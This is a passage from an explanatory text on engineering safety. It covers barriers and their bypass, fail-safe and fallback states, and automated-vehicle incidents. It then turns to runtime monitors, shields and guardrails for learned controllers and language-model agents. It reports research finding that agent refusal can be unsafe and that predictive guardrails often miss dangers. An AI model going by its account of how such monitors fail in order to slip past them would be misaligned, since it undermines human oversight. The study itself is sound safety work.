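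Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest effects of ordinary alerts to clinicians' low response. The same group ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. They divided 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Pennsylvania hospitals into two groups. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

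In the intervention group, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. In the control group, no alert appeared, and pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they already did. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

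Clinicians responded as intended to 111 of the 194 alerts (57%) in the intervention group. In the control group, they did so in 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert.

In Strom and Schinnar's study, the proportion who reordered fell by half, from 86.5% to 43%. They describe the intervention group as 88% less likely to reorder, after adjustment, but this seems to be a reduction in odds. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

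The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These four were among only 52 patients whose prescriptions triggered the alert. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

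The alert's wording may have contributed. It instructed clinicians who urgently needed to prescribe the antibiotic to call the pharmacy, but it instructed those ordering warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic only to discontinue the antibiotic. The message gave no instructions for patients who needed both drugs.

The trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding, so it cannot show whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar say as much. Still, a simple rule shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the share of blocked orders that really are dangerous, *H* the average harm of letting a dangerous one through, and *D* the average harm of blocking a good one. If the alert stops every order, blocking is worthwhile only when

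p × H > (1 − p) × D.

If one blocked order in 20 is dangerous, a hard stop makes sense only when *H* is more than 19 times *D*. If 19 in 20 are dangerous, it can make sense even when *H* is much smaller than *D*.

Later evidence suggests that *p* is often low. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and that many alerts were not clinically relevant. Many of the overrides may therefore be correct, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. The review found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt the user, so replacing them all with passive notices is hard to justify.

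In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard alerts in computerised physician order entry (CPOE) "extremely judiciously". His example of a good use is when a pregnant woman is prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, a case where *p* is close to one.

### Bypass and erosion

People also bypass barriers that slow them down. Suppose an interlock stops a machine six times a shift and each restart takes five minutes. The crew lose half an hour every shift, while the accident the interlock prevents might happen once in decades, so they notice the delay daily and almost never see the benefit. The workers who walked in among live machines at the automated factory were responding to much the same trade-off.

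Hospital staff also work around their electronic record systems. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* reports more workarounds than it could list, and rates the effect of each on safety as an increase, a decrease, negligible or undecided. A workaround is evidence that the system does not fit the work, but it takes a closer look to tell whether it has made anyone less safe.

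Barriers also wear away without anyone deciding to remove them. Someone overrides an interlock for a test and forgets to restore it, or a supervisor allows an exception on a busy day and the exception becomes routine. Leveson considers it very hard to keep people isolated from a hazard over a long period. This weakens the case for any barrier that someone has to put back after each use.

Her main remedy for bypass is to make returning to normal operation quick and easy, so that staff have less reason to disable the protection. The Therac-25 shows the limit of this advice, because its "P" key made restarting very easy but kept the previous settings and required no proof that the machine was safe. A restart should be fast only after the system has checked its own state. For the press, that means a guard switch that resets itself when the guard closes, so that staff don't have to fill in a form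 or fetch a key.

Other remedies are overrides that expire automatically and displays that show which protections are off. Leveson also wants organisations to study how actual practice differs from written procedures and use what they learn to redesign both. Punishing the staff does not remove the half-hour delay.

### When a barrier blocks the safe action

Bypassing a barrier is sometimes the right response, because the barrier can block the action that would prevent a loss. The 1993 landing at Warsaw shows that this can happen even when everyone follows the rules. After a warning of sudden wind changes, the crew approached faster than normal, as their manual instructed. Their airspeed was about 20 knots above the recommended minimum for the aircraft's weight, according to excerpts from the official accident report published by the University of Bielefeld.

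When an Airbus A320 landed on 14 September 1993, its right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The software did not unlock the reverse thrust or the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, until the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, so the aircraft covered 755 metres without either. An analysis from the University of Bielefeld explains that the wheel brakes depended on the wheels reaching 80% of a reference speed, but the tyres were skimming over water and did not spin fast enough. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

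The high speed and wet runway that made braking urgent also made it harder for the computer to detect the landing. The extra speed gave the wings more lift, so the wheels pressed lightly on the ground. The interlock would have worked well on a dry runway at normal speed, when a short delay matters much less. Designers therefore need to test an interlock's sensors in the conditions in which people will most need the action it blocks.

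The locked cockpit door is a harder problem because it can work as intended and still cause a loss. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors to keep attackers out. Crew outside could enter an emergency code to open the door if the pilots were unconscious. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could block it.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door, and the captain tried to break in but could not. The co-pilot deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

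The door kept out the captain, the only person who could have taken back control. A stronger emergency code would have let him in, but it would also have let in a hijacker who had obtained it. No lock setting protects against both threats, because the lock cannot detect which side of the door the attacker is on. The crash does not prove that the doors were a mistake, since judging that would require knowing how many hijackings they have prevented, which nobody can count.

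European regulators responded by recommending that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. This leaves the lock unchanged but ensures that someone inside could open the door. A cabin crew member must then enter whenever a pilot leaves, which can keep the door open longer and gives another person access to the controls. In 2016 the regulators relaxed the advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks.

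## Ways back to a safe state

The captain of Flight 9525 could not return the aircraft to a safe state because the cockpit door kept him out. Barriers make hazardous states harder to enter, but once a system is in one, the outcome depends largely on how quickly something brings it back to safety. Designers often think less about how a system will leave a hazardous state than about how it might enter one. At the Atlas silo, for example, nobody had planned for lowering a fuelled missile.

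### What a usable safe state requires

A route back to safety is useful only if all of the following hold:

1. A safe state exists. Leveson gives the examples of shutdown for a nuclear plant and a sleep state for a spacecraft cruising through space.
2. The system or its operator can tell when to go there.
3. The system can arrive before a loss occurs.
4. The system can stay there. A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat, so it is safe only while its cooling continues.
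5. The system can resume normal operation without re-entering the hazardous state.

Suppose a safe state always exists and each of the other four conditions holds in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others. The return to safety then succeeds in only about 81% of emergencies (0.95⁴). The figures are invented, but they show how a route with no obviously weak part can still fail often.

Leveson notes that a process may have several safe states, depending on conditions. She also advises controlling a hazard with as little damage as possible, though sometimes a shutdown is not enough. A rocket that veers off course could still fall on people after its engine is switched off, so the safest option may be to blow it up.

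### Mechanisms that bring a system back

A system is *fail-safe* if a failure leaves it in a safe state. The simplest way to do this is to design the system so that it needs energy to stay out of its safe state and returns to it when the energy is lost.

Train air brakes come on when the brake pipe loses pressure, whether the pipe has burst or a carriage has come uncoupled. The designer therefore did not have to list every fault that should trigger them.

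A signaller pulls a cable to set the arm of an old railway signal to "clear", and if the cable breaks, gravity drops the arm to "stop". Railways also keep signals at "stop" when they are not in use, so a signaller who forgets about a signal leaves it in the safe position. Leveson gives a similar example of a deep-sea diving vessel that uses electromagnets to hold its ballast. If the power fails, the ballast drops and the vessel rises to the surface.

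These mechanisms protect only against failures that remove the energy. Ice can freeze a signal arm at "clear", where it stays even if the cable breaks. A burst brake pipe also stops a train wherever it is, even in a tunnel with a carriage on fire.

A *dead-man switch* requires a person to supply a continuous signal. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and if the driver collapses and lets go, the train brakes. The switch detects only pressure, so it does not detect a daydreaming driver, and a driver who slumps forward may keep a pedal pressed. Some operators find the constant pressing tiring and wedge the pedal down.

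A *watchdog timer* can return a machine to a safe state when its control program hangs. For example, a program might complete a cycle every 50 milliseconds and restart a 200-millisecond timer at the end of each cycle. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and a separate circuit stops the machine. A shorter limit would stop the machine sooner, but would also stop it when the program was merely slow.

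The program must restart the watchdog timer at the end of its full cycle, after it has checked its results. If a separate routine restarts the timer, it may keep doing so while the main program is stuck. Even a well-placed watchdog detects only a program that has stopped, not one that produces wrong results on time. The Therac-25's software was still running during the overdoses at Tyler, so a watchdog alone would not have prevented them.

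Computers can also send each other regular messages, which Leveson calls health checks, to confirm that they are working. She warns that designers must keep the response to a health check distinct from normal inputs. The test messages behind the false attack warnings of 1980 were health checks.

An emergency stop, or panic button, depends on a person to press it. Leveson requires that it be within reach when needed and that operators train to react quickly. Her requirement for a single action matters most here, because a frightened person is likely to get a sequence of steps wrong. A needless press usually interrupts production for a few minutes.

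Software can also recover by restoring an earlier saved state. Engineers call this backward recovery, and the same idea underlies undoing an AI agent's actions. It depends on detecting the error before the error does any damage. Forward recovery instead keeps the program running, for example by ignoring one bad cycle. Leveson considers detection the real problem in software recovery.

### Three kinds of stop

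Pressing a stop button can mean different things to a machine. Leveson distinguishes three kinds of shutdown, to which the table adds illustrative risks.

| Kind of stop | What the machine does | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Cuts power to all circuits | The power is holding something up |
| Production stop | Finishes the current task, then stops | The current task is the danger |
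| Protection stop | Stops at once but may keep power on | The live circuits are the danger |

Suppose a scrapyard crane is carrying a car on an electromagnet when someone walks underneath. An emergency stop that cuts all power would drop the car on them. A production stop would keep the car swinging overhead until the crane had delivered it. The right choice is a protection stop, which halts the arm and leaves the magnet on. But if the magnet's wiring catches fire, someone needs to lower the car to the ground before cutting the power.

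With three buttons, the operator would have the right option in each case but would have to choose it in a hurry. A single button provides the single action that Leveson asks for and removes that choice, but the designer must then work out in advance what the button should do in each state of the crane.

### Fallback states and the return to normal

Many systems have something between full operation and a dead stop. Leveson lists five kinds of fallback state. A passenger lift could have all of them:

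| Fallback state | Meaning | In a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Partial shutdown | The system keeps some of its functions | It travels slowly to the nearest floor |
| Hold | The system does no useful work but acts to stay safe | It waits at a floor with its doors open |
| Emergency shutdown | The system shuts down completely | The power goes off and the brakes grip |
| Manual or external control | Someone else takes over | A firefighter operates it with a key |
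| Restart | The system moves back towards normal | It makes a test run without passengers |

A hold is different from freezing every command, which is what the computer at the English batch reactor did. Designers must specify what triggers each fallback state and how the system moves between these states. They must also make sure operators know when the system changes state. Leveson describes automated systems that failed so gracefully that their operators did not realise anything was wrong until they had to take control, and were unprepared to do so.

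A system can switch rapidly between normal operation and a safe state if the same threshold triggers both changes. Suppose a machine shuts down when a bearing reaches 90°C and restarts when it falls below 90°C. If the reading wavers between 89.9 and 90.1, the machine may stop and start six times a minute. Leveson calls this "ping-ponging", and her remedy is *hysteresis*, which means making the condition for returning to normal stricter than the condition for leaving it. For example, the machine might stop at 90°C and restart only after the bearing cools to 70°C.

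Rapid switching is hazardous because start-up is one of the more dangerous phases of operation. If one restart in 10,000 puts the machine into a hazardous state, a machine that restarts six times a minute would enter that state about once every 28 hours, compared with about once in 27 years for a machine that restarts once a day. Hysteresis does not help if the fault is permanent, because the bearing will cool, the machine will restart, and the bearing will heat up again. Designers therefore often limit the number of automatic restarts, after which someone must inspect the machine.

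### Systems that cannot stop

The nearest safe state for an aircraft in flight is on a runway, which may be hours away, so the aircraft has to keep flying after a failure. Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it can keep working after a failure.

Leveson's lecture lists what aircraft need to stay safe after a failure. Designers duplicate parts and isolate them so that the failure of one does not damage another. They make the structure strong enough to survive some damage, and they provide a way for pilots to find out what has failed, because the aircraft may need different handling. The crew also need procedures they have practised. Some military aircraft are too unstable to fly by hand, so the crew cannot just switch off the main computers if they fail. These aircraft carry an analogue backup with fewer functions.

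Designers can also choose which part breaks first. If a jet engine loses several fan blades, the imbalance can shake it hard enough to destroy the wing. Leveson explains that the engine's mounting is built to give way before the wing, so the engine falls off and the aircraft flies on without it.

The longer it takes to reach safety, the more reliable the remaining equipment must be. Suppose an aircraft has two engines, each of which fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and the nearest runway is three hours away. After one engine fails, the chance that the other fails before landing is about 3 in 100,000. A vehicle that could stop safely within 20 seconds would need its remaining equipment for only 1/540 of that time, so at the same failure rate, the chance of a second failure before it stopped would be about 1 in 18 million.

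If one engine on a twin-engine aircraft fails, a route closer to airports and more reliable engines both reduce the chance that the other engine will fail before the aircraft can land. Neither helps much against a common cause such as contaminated fuel, which can stop both engines within minutes.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

A car can reach a safe state more easily than an aircraft because it can stop almost anywhere. Automated-vehicle engineers call the stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) summarizes the definition from SAE, an engineering standards body, as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when it cannot or should not continue its trip.

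Where a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. According to *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the car then stopped, misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her, but she survived.

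The car was closer to a safe state before it pulled over than while it was doing so. Pulling over after a minor side collision reduces the hazard by getting the car out of traffic, but it increases the hazard when a person is under the car.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The car's choice of a safe state was therefore only as good as its process model, which is especially likely to be wrong during a collision.

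When a car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, staying put is probably a better default than moving. Let *q* be the chance that someone is under the car, *H* the harm of moving if so, and *D* the harm of staying in the lane. Moving makes sense only when *q* × *H* is less than *D*. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only if the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and just after such a collision it is far higher. But staying put would be wrong on a railway crossing with a train coming, so the car cannot have a rule of never moving after a collision.

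### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco caused a problem by stopping. A fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo runs hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, and some stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing, so other drivers had to swerve around them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars freezing mid-ride across the city.

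Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why some of its cars were delayed at intersections during a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. A spike in confirmation requests led to a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals.

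Asking for help is a form of external control, and it works as long as few cars need it at once. Suppose the people who answer can handle ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If an outage raises the rate to 12, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 minutes for an answer. A modest overload is therefore enough to stop a fleet. These numbers are invented, and Waymo gives no figures for its requests or delays.

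Each car's request may have been sensible, since a pause before an unlit junction is usually harmless. But the outage made many cars pause at the same time, a problem that testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed. Waymo says the strategy had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo then paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Pulling over was the right response here, although it had been wrong for the Cruise car. Waymo also began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also relaxes a check the company had introduced out of caution. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the check caught a mistake, which Waymo does not report.

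### A car that stops when its driver does not respond

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but still have a driver who can take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for such systems. They may operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The version in force since January 2023 requires roughly this sequence:

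1. The car monitors the driver. If it cannot confirm from at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, that the driver has been available in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, the car asks the driver to take over.
2. The car also asks the driver to take over if it detects a fault or reaches conditions that it cannot handle. It shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens. Meanwhile it keeps driving.
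3. Within four seconds, the car makes the warning stronger.
4. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It may begin at once after a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
5. The car stops in the place that minimises the risk under the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane.
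6. The system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input.

The driver gets the first chance to act, but the car can stop without the driver. When a handover is planned, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. The ten-second minimum wait before the manoeuvre is not evidence that drivers can take over safely in that time. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during those ten seconds.

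After such a stop, the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine. This is a strong form of hysteresis, since it prevents the car from driving off by itself and stopping again because of the same fault.

The regulation requires protection against switching the system off by accident, for example with a double press of the button, and the driver must have control of the steering. Switching off the automation at speed does not lead to a safe state, because it leaves a moving car that needs a driver. An accidental press would increase the hazard, so it makes sense to require more than one input. This appears to break Leveson's single-action rule, but that rule applies to actions that lead to a safe state.

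The weakest point is where the car stops. The regulation requires the greatest achievable reduction in risk, but on a busy motorway this may still leave the car stationary in a live lane. The original version limited cars to 60 km/h. Cars may now go faster only if they can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, which makes them more likely to reach the hard shoulder. If a car cannot get there, its occupants depend on the drivers behind noticing its hazard lights.

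### The rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Council of the EU had also listed Regulation 157 among those the forum might amend that week, so some details of the sequence above may have changed.

One of the new rules is UN Regulation No. 185. In minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on how manufacturers manage safety, their argument that the vehicles are safe, and monitoring of the vehicles in service.

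The new rules use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The car might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. The guidance does not prescribe how the car should reach this state, which is expected to vary with the situation. This flexibility is reasonable given the Cruise and San Francisco cases, which called for opposite responses, but it leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement.

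It also makes reports from the road more important. In an April 2026 comment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but did not define an unsafe stopping place or require them to report a stop in one. Under that draft, a car that stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked an ambulance could count as a successful fallback. The drafters revised the fallback requirements again before the vote, so the final text may differ on this point.

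## Calculating the last moment at which recovery is possible

A fallback helps only if the system starts it early enough. For some machines, engineers can calculate the latest moment the fallback can start and still work, and a computer can then enforce that deadline.

### Harmless now, but beyond rescue

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on automatic safety systems, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not touched the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

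In a state like this, nothing the controller can do will prevent the crash. A state is *recoverable* if some available sequence of actions avoids the wall indefinitely. The recoverable states form the recoverable set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel.

A controller therefore has to stay inside the recoverable set. One that only avoids touching the wall may enter a doomed state without breaking any rule. The recovery rate *r* in the formula a × b / (r + b) is zero in a doomed state, so every entry ends in a loss.

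### What a slow reaction costs

A car moving at speed *v* with a braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If a person has to notice a wall ahead and react before braking, the car keeps its full speed during the reaction time. The reaction times below are illustrative.

| Who brakes | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 80 m from the wall |
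|---|---|---|
| A computer with no delay | 40 m | 28 m/s |
| A person who takes 2 seconds | 80 m | 20 m/s |
| A person who takes 5 seconds | 140 m | 13 m/s |

At 20 m/s and 100 metres from the wall, the computer has 60 metres to spare, but the person who takes five seconds to react is already too late. Relying on a person therefore leaves fewer states that are safe to enter, so the designer must keep the car slower or further from the wall. The designer must also plan for a slow reaction, because a margin based on the average reaction time would be too short about half the time.

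### Control barrier functions

Let *d* be the distance to the wall, and define

h = d − v²/(2a).

This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully now. It is positive while there is room to spare, zero at the last moment for braking, and negative once the car can no longer stop in time.

A *control barrier function* is a safety margin like *h* for which the controller can always obey a certain rule. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the rule, which in its simplest form lets the margin fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value:

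dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The designer chooses the constant γ. If the car brakes at a rate *u*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *u*, so dh/dt = −v(1 − u/a). Putting this into the rule gives the least braking it permits:

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

For a car at 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second, the rule works out as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | What the rule requires |
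|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Do not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake fully, at 5 m/s² |

If the margin falls as fast as the rule allows, it equals h(0) × e^(−γt) at time t. It halves every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero, so a car that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. A larger γ lets the car come closer before it has to brake, but then makes it brake harder.

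Earlier versions of the rule did not let the margin fall at all. The car would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues describe such conditions as stronger than necessary. Under the newer rule, a computer can pass on the driver's command unchanged if the command complies, and otherwise choose the closest one that does.

The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the real car, the computer has the correct distance and speed, and the brakes can always deliver what the rule requires. The proof also requires commands that do not jump as the state changes.

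Ames and colleagues add that the rule will drive a system back into the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out, but the car's brakes may be too weak for this. At 38 metres, *h* is −2 and the rule requires braking at 5.25 m/s², more than the brakes can supply. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the safe set, which is a good reason to leave a buffer in front of the wall.

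Finding *h* is easy for a car and a wall. For other systems, Ames and colleagues suggest choosing an emergency manoeuvre, simulating it from the current state, and taking the smallest safety margin along the way as *h*. If the manoeuvre is full braking, this gives the formula above. The method is conservative because it treats a state as unrecoverable when braking would fail, even if swerving would have saved the car. It may therefore restrict the controller far more than safety requires, and the computation becomes difficult for systems with many variables.

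### Runtime assurance

A *runtime assurance* system checks a controller's commands while the machine is operating and overrides the unsafe ones. In the common *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted controller runs the machine, a simple monitor checks the margin, and a verified backup controller takes over when the margin runs out. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a person. Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they don't have to repeat that work when someone updates the untrusted controller.

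*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as one formula, which passes the command on if the predicted next state is safe and otherwise uses the backup. Suppose the monitor checks a car ten times a second, and the main controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. Accelerating for a tenth of a second would use up about 3.2 metres of margin, so the monitor allows it if five metres are left but brakes if only three are left.

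The best-known success came in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem and knew how to fix it, but he couldn't control the student's aircraft.

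Hobbs and colleagues explain how the designers chose when the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers concluded that a rescue would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false rescue would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

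This timing leaves operators little chance to recover. A pilot who needed two seconds to respond would need a warning at least two seconds before the deadline, when an alert pilot might still be planning to pull up. Warnings that early would often be a nuisance, whereas an automatic system can wait until closer to the deadline to act.

Auto GCAS also monitors its own equipment, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If a subsystem it needs has failed, it does not act, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

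More recent work replaces the pilot with learned controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on mobile robots following a path. The main controller had learned by imitating examples, and backup controllers could take over from it. A single backup can rescue the robot only from states in that backup's certified region, which limits what the main controller may do, so their design switches between several backups to cover a larger region. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

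### Shielding

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of those trials may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a *shield* that blocks any action after which the program might be unable to avoid a failure. A shield serves the same purpose as a control barrier function, but for separate choices, such as opening or closing a valve, rather than continuous ones, such as how hard to brake.

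To build a shield, a computer treats safety as a game against the environment. It removes every state in which the environment could force a failure on the next move, whatever the program does. Some of the remaining states may lead only to removed ones, so it removes those too and repeats the process until nothing changes. The states that remain form the recoverable set.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second can flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

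Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. Three seconds of inflow could add six litres, so the shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. From 93, the level could reach 99, just short of full. If the valve opened at 94, the tank could fill completely before the valve could close again. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, because the tank could lose three litres in the three seconds after the valve closes. Limits of 0 and 100 would have been useless, because by then the valve could not respond in time.

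A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works on a program that has already finished training. But if a program receives the normal reward after each replacement, the reward doesn't discourage unsafe choices, so the shield must stay on.

The proof holds only if the real tank behaves as the designer assumed. If a faulty valve let in three litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow in less than three seconds even if the shield worked perfectly.

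### Language-model agents

Researchers are now trying the same approach on AI agents that use language models and software tools to pursue a goal. The usual safeguard flags a bad action and refuses it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing to act is not always safe. If an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle and refuses to steer, the car crashes. The computer at the English batch reactor froze its controls, which was unsafe for the same reason.

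An agent's recoverable set, the states from which it can still avoid failure, can be defined much as it would be for a car. The designer specifies a margin to failure, such as how far a user's bank balance is above the monthly cost of living. The value of a state is the smallest margin that would ever occur if the agent did its best to stay safe from then on. If that value is negative, failure is unavoidable. Failure can therefore be unavoidable while the balance still looks healthy, for example if a shopping agent has already committed the user to payments that will empty the account.

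Nobody can calculate this value exactly for a language model, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate it and to propose a safe alternative when the agent's action would be unsafe. They report that in simulated driving, online commerce and driver assistance, the trained model detected danger more accurately than existing safeguards and balanced safety and performance better than refusal did. Because this monitor is a trained model, the proofs for simple, verified monitors do not apply to it.

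A larger comparison gives less encouraging results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In one setting, a language model predicted the consequences of each action, and the system sent risky actions back for revision. The table compares this setting with one without prediction. The office scores run from 0 to 100.

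| Agent's model | Office safety score | Office task completion | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved the safety score on office tasks for all four models, but on household tasks it clearly helped only one. It required processing about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household ones. Showing the prediction to the agent without blocking anything lowered the office safety score for two of the four models.

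Recovery depends most on detecting danger early, but the predictions became less reliable further ahead and often missed dangers even when their overall accuracy was good. If one step in 20 is risky, a predictor that labels every step safe is 95% accurate but misses every risky step.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the warning contains. When they verified predictions by running the action in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, violations still occurred later in the task. An action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state the agent cannot safely leave.

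These systems lack much of what makes the Simplex architecture trustworthy. In the main tests, the same language model chose the action and predicted its consequences, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong. The backup was another attempt by the same agent.

### Monitors around AI in nuclear plants

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report on how regulation could safely allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. The report distinguishes between automatic monitors of the AI's inputs, of its internal condition and of its outputs. The AI should operate only where it is both safe and known to work well, and the monitors should step in when it leaves that region.

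Adelard, a safety consultancy, is most doubtful about the first two types. It advises against relying heavily on monitors that try to detect inputs unlike the training data, because they depend on that same data. It also warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability. Limits on outputs, such as an interlock on the valves of a cooling system, are easier to justify, but tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

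Adelard expects that the AI's backup will usually be a person, because if conventional software could do the AI's job, the plant would probably use it instead. The designer must then add that person's reaction time to the calculation, as with the braking car.

For fully autonomous AI, Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could list every possible sequence of actions, let alone decide which are safe. A monitor could then react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state, which may be too late.

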